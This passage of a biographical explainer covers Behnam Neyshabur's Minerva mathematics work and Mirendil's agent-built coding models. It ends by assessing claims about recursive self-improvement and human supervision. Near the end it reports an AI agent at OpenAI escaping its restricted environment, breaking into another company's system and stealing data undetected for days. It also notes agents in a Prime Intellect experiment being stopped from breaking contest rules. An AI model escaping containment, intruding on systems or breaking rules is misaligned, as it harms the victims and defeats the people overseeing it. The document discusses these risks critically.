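Minerva had no calculator and could not run code, so it wrote out its solutions in words and symbols. The team improved its accuracy by *majority voting*, generating many solutions to the same problem and choosing the most common final answer. Voting can find the right answer even when most of the solutions are wrong, because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. For example, if 20 of 64 solutions give the correct answer, 18, and the other 44 are spread over a dozen wrong answers, with no more than 8 for any one of them, voting picks 18.

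The results for the largest model were:

| Test | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, voting | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 54.9% |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science problems from MIT) | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% | – |

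The mathematical training helped most on MATH, where it nearly quadrupled the score before any voting. It added little on the simpler word problems, where Minerva beat the earlier record of 74.4%, set by PaLM with voting, by only about four points.

To see what went wrong, the team examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-weight model solved and the smallest model did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly in 82, miscalculated in 70, misunderstood the question in 22 and used a false fact in 16. Length was also still a difficulty. The largest model got over 80% of 10-digit additions right, but only a little over 20% of 18-digit additions.

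The automatic scoring checked only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could also be marked correct. The team read the medium-sized model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The 30% figure is rough because the team read only 20 solutions at each level, and some of those had wrong answers and were excluded from the calculation.

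Memorization could also have explained the high scores. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the model had answered correctly and most consistently, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and accuracy did not clearly fall.

These scores were the best on record in 2022, though Lewkowycz and colleagues still put Minerva well below human performance. AI has advanced much further in mathematics since then. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

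### His closest collaborators

An appendix to the Minerva paper lists what each of its 14 authors did. Neyshabur, Aitor Lewkowycz, Guy Gur-Ari and Vedant Misra led the project from beginning to end. Neyshabur, Lewkowycz, Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer worked on voting and other ways of getting better answers from the finished model. Lewkowycz also prepared the web pages, trained the models and helped prepare the preprints. Dyer helped collect the test problems and designed the memorization checks with two colleagues. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the model for Blueshift in *Minerva*, a post on Google's research site.

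Lewkowycz, Dyer and Gur-Ari also co-authored the length study. Dyer and Neyshabur worked together on the Block-Recurrent Transformer, a language-model design that reads a long text in blocks and carries information forward from one to the next. According to the abstract on Neyshabur's Google profile, it predicted very long texts much better than an established long-text design and ran twice as fast. Neyshabur returned to an older question in a 2021 paper with Gur-Ari on whether wider networks do better when the number of weights stays the same.

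Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi were equal advisers on algorithmic prompting, which Hattie Zhou worked on as an intern. Neyshabur's homepage lists nine papers he wrote with Sedghi, most of them closer to his earlier research. In one, they and two colleagues studied averaging the weights of two separately trained networks, which often produces a network much worse than either. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so a unit in one network may correspond to a unit in a different position in the other. The four found evidence that accounting for these differences in order removes much of the problem.

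In another paper with Sedghi, closer to the subject of his Google work, the team pretrained large image models and tested them on other tasks. As the models improved at the pretraining task, their performance on many of the other tasks levelled off. In some cases, it could improve only if performance on the pretraining task got worse.

### His part in Gemini

Neyshabur gives his position at Google as "Gemini Team Lead (co-leading the Blueshift team)". This probably means that he co-led Blueshift's contribution to Gemini, not that he led Gemini as a whole. It isn't clear from the title which of Gemini's abilities or versions he worked on.

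His publication list adds little to this. It includes reports on Gemini, Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, a related family of smaller models, but he lists all four under the teams' collective names. Many people worked on each report, so his credit doesn't show how much he contributed. The Gemini 2.5 report came out in 2025, after he had moved to Anthropic, so his credit for it is presumably for work he did before leaving Google.

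## Automating AI research: Anthropic and Mirendil

At Google, Neyshabur's teams wrote out algorithms for a model to follow and chose the mathematics it would learn from. Since late 2024, he has worked on systems meant to automate that kind of research work.

### The Discovery team

At Anthropic, Neyshabur co-led the Discovery team, which was trying to build an AI Scientist/Engineer. He writes on his homepage that the team worked on every stage of building a model and looked for the missing abilities that held the AI scientist back. For example, a model that writes excellent code can't run a week-long experiment if it loses track of results from earlier in the week.

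Kleiner Perkins, which has invested in Mirendil, also credits him with co-leading the work on computer use, Claude's ability to operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. He doesn't mention this in his own summary of the job.

There is no sign that safety drew Neyshabur to Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety company. He describes the job in terms of capabilities, and the articles in The Next Web and MoveTheNeedle.news don't mention any alignment or safety research by him. This is only weak evidence about his motives, since AI companies leave much of their research unpublished and both articles were about a funding round.

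### Harsh Mehta and the purpose of Mirendil

Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in the same month as Neyshabur. The two had worked together at Google on language models for long texts and published a paper on them with two others in 2022, according to the bibliography site dblp. Mehta's work at Anthropic was even closer to what Mirendil does now. He built the first version of the company's internal platform for automating AI research, at times working alone, The Next Web reports.

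In an early description of Mirendil, Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi wrote in *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* that it would do AI-driven research for fields such as biology and materials science. By June 2026 Neyshabur was calling the plan "AI for AI for science", meaning that Mirendil would automate building models, which scientists would then use. With such a system, a university biology lab without a machine-learning team could build its own model for finding drug targets. Neyshabur gave the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease.

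Mirendil raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation in June 2026, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. In November it raised another $1 billion from a group that included Google, Neyshabur's former employer. Rojas notes that the company gave no new valuation, but MoveTheNeedle.news cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that puts it at $5 billion.

### One researcher and a team of agents

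Mirendil published its first result in October 2026. One researcher, working with AI agents, had pretrained a coding model called Mirendil-Base, which has between 100 billion and 500 billion weights. The project took three and a half months and cost less than $10 million in computing, including the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run.

The company made the task harder on purpose. *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that the researcher and the agents started without any existing code or pretraining framework. They used general libraries such as PyTorch and took some popular open-source projects as examples.

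杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明*, adds that Mirendil-Base was trained only on public data, such as GitHub code and web pages, and without *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. With distillation, a good score might only have shown that Mirendil-Base had picked up abilities from a model built by a large team.

The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and tracked down errors. The researcher decided what to try, which results to trust and when to step in.

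The phrase "one researcher" leaves out much of other people's work, though. Mirendil-Base was the company's first model, so the agents that built it must have run on models from other developers, which neither 字母榜 nor 杨 names. The researcher also worked at a company with about 20 experienced researchers and engineers.

The low cost doesn't show much about the agents either. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports that Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, at predicting text with about $0.5 million of computing, and beat every public open base model with about $4 million. These sums seem to cover fewer expenses than Mirendil's, but they suggest that pretraining a good model has become cheap for other reasons too. Mirendil's result stands out for how little human labour it took.

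### How good is the model?

Mirendil compared its model with others on code from seven outside software projects that it had not used in training. Each model predicted the code piece by piece, and a lower score meant better predictions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first with 0.193. Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, followed by GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base.

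字母榜 calls the score cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability a model gave to the code that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of p pays −log₂ p bits. That is nothing for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 6.6 bits for 1%. To compare models that divide text into different tokens, researchers usually add up these costs and divide by the length of the text in bytes, which gives *bits per byte*:

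bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token, given everything before it) / number of bytes

In ordinary code, one character takes one byte. *Parameter Golf*, an account of a six-week model-training contest, notes that a model with no knowledge gives each of the 256 possible bytes the same probability and scores exactly 8.

Dividing by tokens instead would give misleading results. Suppose one model treats "return" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. Another splits it into "re" and "turn" and gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The two models predicted the word equally well, but the first has a loss of 3 bits per token and the second only 1.5. Both have a loss of 3/6 = 0.5 bits per byte.

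If Mirendil's figures are read as bits per byte, the two leading models are fairly close. Kimi K3 would encode a 40-character line in about 7.7 bits on average and Mirendil-Base in about 8.9, which correspond to giving the exact line a probability of roughly 1 in 210 and 1 in 470, respectively.

The real gap between Kimi K3 and Mirendil-Base is probably wider. Mirendil-Base is a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, while Kimi K3 has had further training to make it useful. 字母榜 explains that further training usually makes a model worse at this kind of prediction, yet Kimi K3 still did better. The comparison with the DeepSeek and Nemotron models is fairer because they are base models too.

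Mirendil tested its model on seven outside repositories, which removes one possible source of bias. Magic, by contrast, reports results on private code. Competitors are unlikely to have trained on such code, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and if the code is Magic's own, its model may be better suited to the house style. Mirendil-Base had no such advantage. The test may even have favoured its competitors, since they could have trained on some of the repositories. But Mirendil ran the test itself, and seven repositories are a small sample.

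Predicting code is also different from getting software to work. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) doubts that the usual text-prediction tests can pick out the best designs for coding agents. Chai scores only the commands and edits an agent writes, then checks whether the agent can solve real software problems. A model with 905 million weights, trained from scratch on records of agents at work, solved 34 of 91 problems. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Mirendil's test doesn't measure whether Mirendil-Base can deliver working fixes. There seems to be no independent evaluation of Mirendil-Base.

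### Fern and Lor

In late October, Mirendil announced Fern, which it made by training Mirendil-Base for a short further period. Fern's main selling point is that it can take in up to 10 million tokens at once. 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, equates this to about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. A researcher could give Fern an entire codebase and several days of agents' logs, and ask why a training run failed.

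Fern may be able to take in that much text and still fail to find a relevant line in it. Mirendil has checked Fern's basic long-text abilities on RULER, a standard set of tests, and promised fuller results. Outsiders could not yet run their own checks in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that access to Fern was still "coming soon".

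Lor is the platform that runs Mirendil's agents, using Fern or models from other developers. A researcher can follow the agents' progress, stop any of them and decide what to pursue next. Mirendil uses Lor every day. In November it was free to a limited group of invited testers, so its eventual price was unknown.

Two larger base models were also in training in October. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 0.5 to 2 trillion weights, was 80% done. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was 19% done and, according to 字母榜, scored nearly as high as Large.

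### His case for recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI building better AI, which then does that work better. People use the term for different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes systems that revise their own answers or train on data they generated, as well as systems that carry out AI research. Mirendil uses the term for systems that carry out AI research. It expects its models to help build their successors, and each improvement to make the next model cheaper and faster to build.

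Mirendil-Base covers only the first part of that loop, because other developers' models built it. The company says it hasn't reached fully autonomous self-improvement but thinks it is closer than before.

Neyshabur and Mirendil have argued for this plan in interviews and announcements. They say that AI can do AI research and that this is the shortest path to faster science. They also argue that the large labs keep this ability to themselves, so someone should make it available to everyone, and that people can supervise the risks.

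#### Can AI do AI research?

Mirendil-Base is good evidence that agents can do much of the engineering in AI research. It is weaker evidence that they can do the rest, because a person chose the ideas and judged the results.

An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests that the distinction matters. The company had two coding agents, Codex and Claude, work on a contest to train a model as fast as possible. When asked for new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes to stop them from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. Agents have improved quickly, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

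Even very fast engineering may speed up research less than one would expect. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent on writing and fixing code and six on training runs and decisions. If agents cut the four weeks to almost nothing, the project still takes about six weeks, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

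Anthropic's own figures fit this. The company reports that its Mythos model increased the number of lines of merged code (code accepted into a project) eightfold. But the self-reported productivity gain in the system card for Mythos Preview is only about fourfold. Another self-reported estimate, from the research organization METR, was about twofold.

Both Anthropic and METR urge great caution about these estimates. A trial in which researchers did some of their work with AI and some without it would be more reliable in principle, but it is hard to get an accurate figure from one.

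#### Is it the shortest path to faster science?

The Next Web reports that the founders themselves use the phrase "shortest path". The reasoning is that a tool for building models can help every field that uses models, whereas a model for materials science, for example, helps only that field. If the tool improves itself, all those fields benefit again.

How much a field gains from agents depends on what it lacks. Building Neyshabur's Alzheimer's model requires health records from people whom doctors have followed for years, including some who developed the disease. Agents could shorten the model-building from months to days, but they couldn't shorten the years of follow-up. They would help more in a field that has plenty of data and lacks only people who can train models on it.

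Mirendil has not yet tested this part of its case in public. In October and November, it announced a coding model, a version of that model for AI researchers and a platform for running agents. In its November announcement, Mirendil says the new money will let it help science "in a more direct way than we've done before".

#### Do the large labs keep it to themselves?

Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, but its terms forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, a Mirendil investor, told *The Wall Street Journal* that labs with such rules are "rational economic actors" and that the alternative has to come from an independent company.

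This is only partly right. The labs keep their internal research platforms, and sometimes their strongest models, to themselves, but they sell capable coding agents to almost anyone. Prime Intellect, for example, was able to use Codex and Claude for its experiment. A rule against competing services also wouldn't necessarily stop a biology lab from building a model of drug targets.

Mirendil isn't fully independent of the large companies either. Google is one of its investors, and Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google's AI chips.

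#### Should everyone have it?

Even if the labs hoard the ability, that doesn't mean everyone should have it. The best argument for wider access is that a few companies would otherwise control a technology that could speed up all the others, and would choose which problems to use it on. A hospital or a small robotics firm might have to wait a long time to use it.

Anthropic argues against it on security grounds. It told the *Journal* that its ban on building rivals is standard among model providers and helps keep frontier AI away from foreign adversaries. The ban also protects Anthropic's business, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. Unless Mirendil screens its customers, a platform that lets one person do the work of a large team would do the same for someone with bad intentions. The invitation-only beta lets Mirendil screen them for now, but screening becomes harder as it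 opens Lor to more people.

Wide access is still some way off. 字母榜 points out that $10 million is far more than most individuals and small teams can afford, and that few engineers could direct agents as well as Mirendil's researcher. It adds that Mirendil-Base is meant for researchers and engineers inside frontier labs, who already have more access than anyone else.

#### Can people supervise the risk?

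Anthropic has warned that people could lose control of an AI that changes its own code while nobody checks the changes. According to The Next Web, Mirendil's founders see this as a problem to supervise rather than avoid, but the article doesn't explain how they would supervise it.

Lor gives some idea of what they have in mind, since a researcher can watch the agents, stop them and review their results. But a large group of agents produces too much work for one person to review. If 300 agents run for three days, they produce 21,600 hours of activity, and one person working eight-hour days would need more than seven years to watch it all at normal speed. In practice, other AI systems have to do most of the watching, so oversight depends on whether people can trust those systems. Prime Intellect handed much of its checking to a monitoring agent even in a project with only two agents.

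An incident at OpenAI shows how supervision can fail. Der Spiegel (2026) describes an AI agent that escaped its restricted environment, reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. Nobody discovered it for several days, and Mirendil expects its own agents to work for days at a stretch.

The incident doesn't prove that supervision is impossible, and a company that expects such failures can limit what its agents can reach. The Mirendil-Base project was also an easier case than the one Anthropic warns about, because a person still decided which results to trust. If Mirendil automates more of the research, agents will make more of those decisions, and researchers will have less direct knowledge to help them catch mistakes or deception. Neyshabur's claim that people can supervise the process is therefore more plausible for Mirendil's current system than for the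 one it hopes to build.
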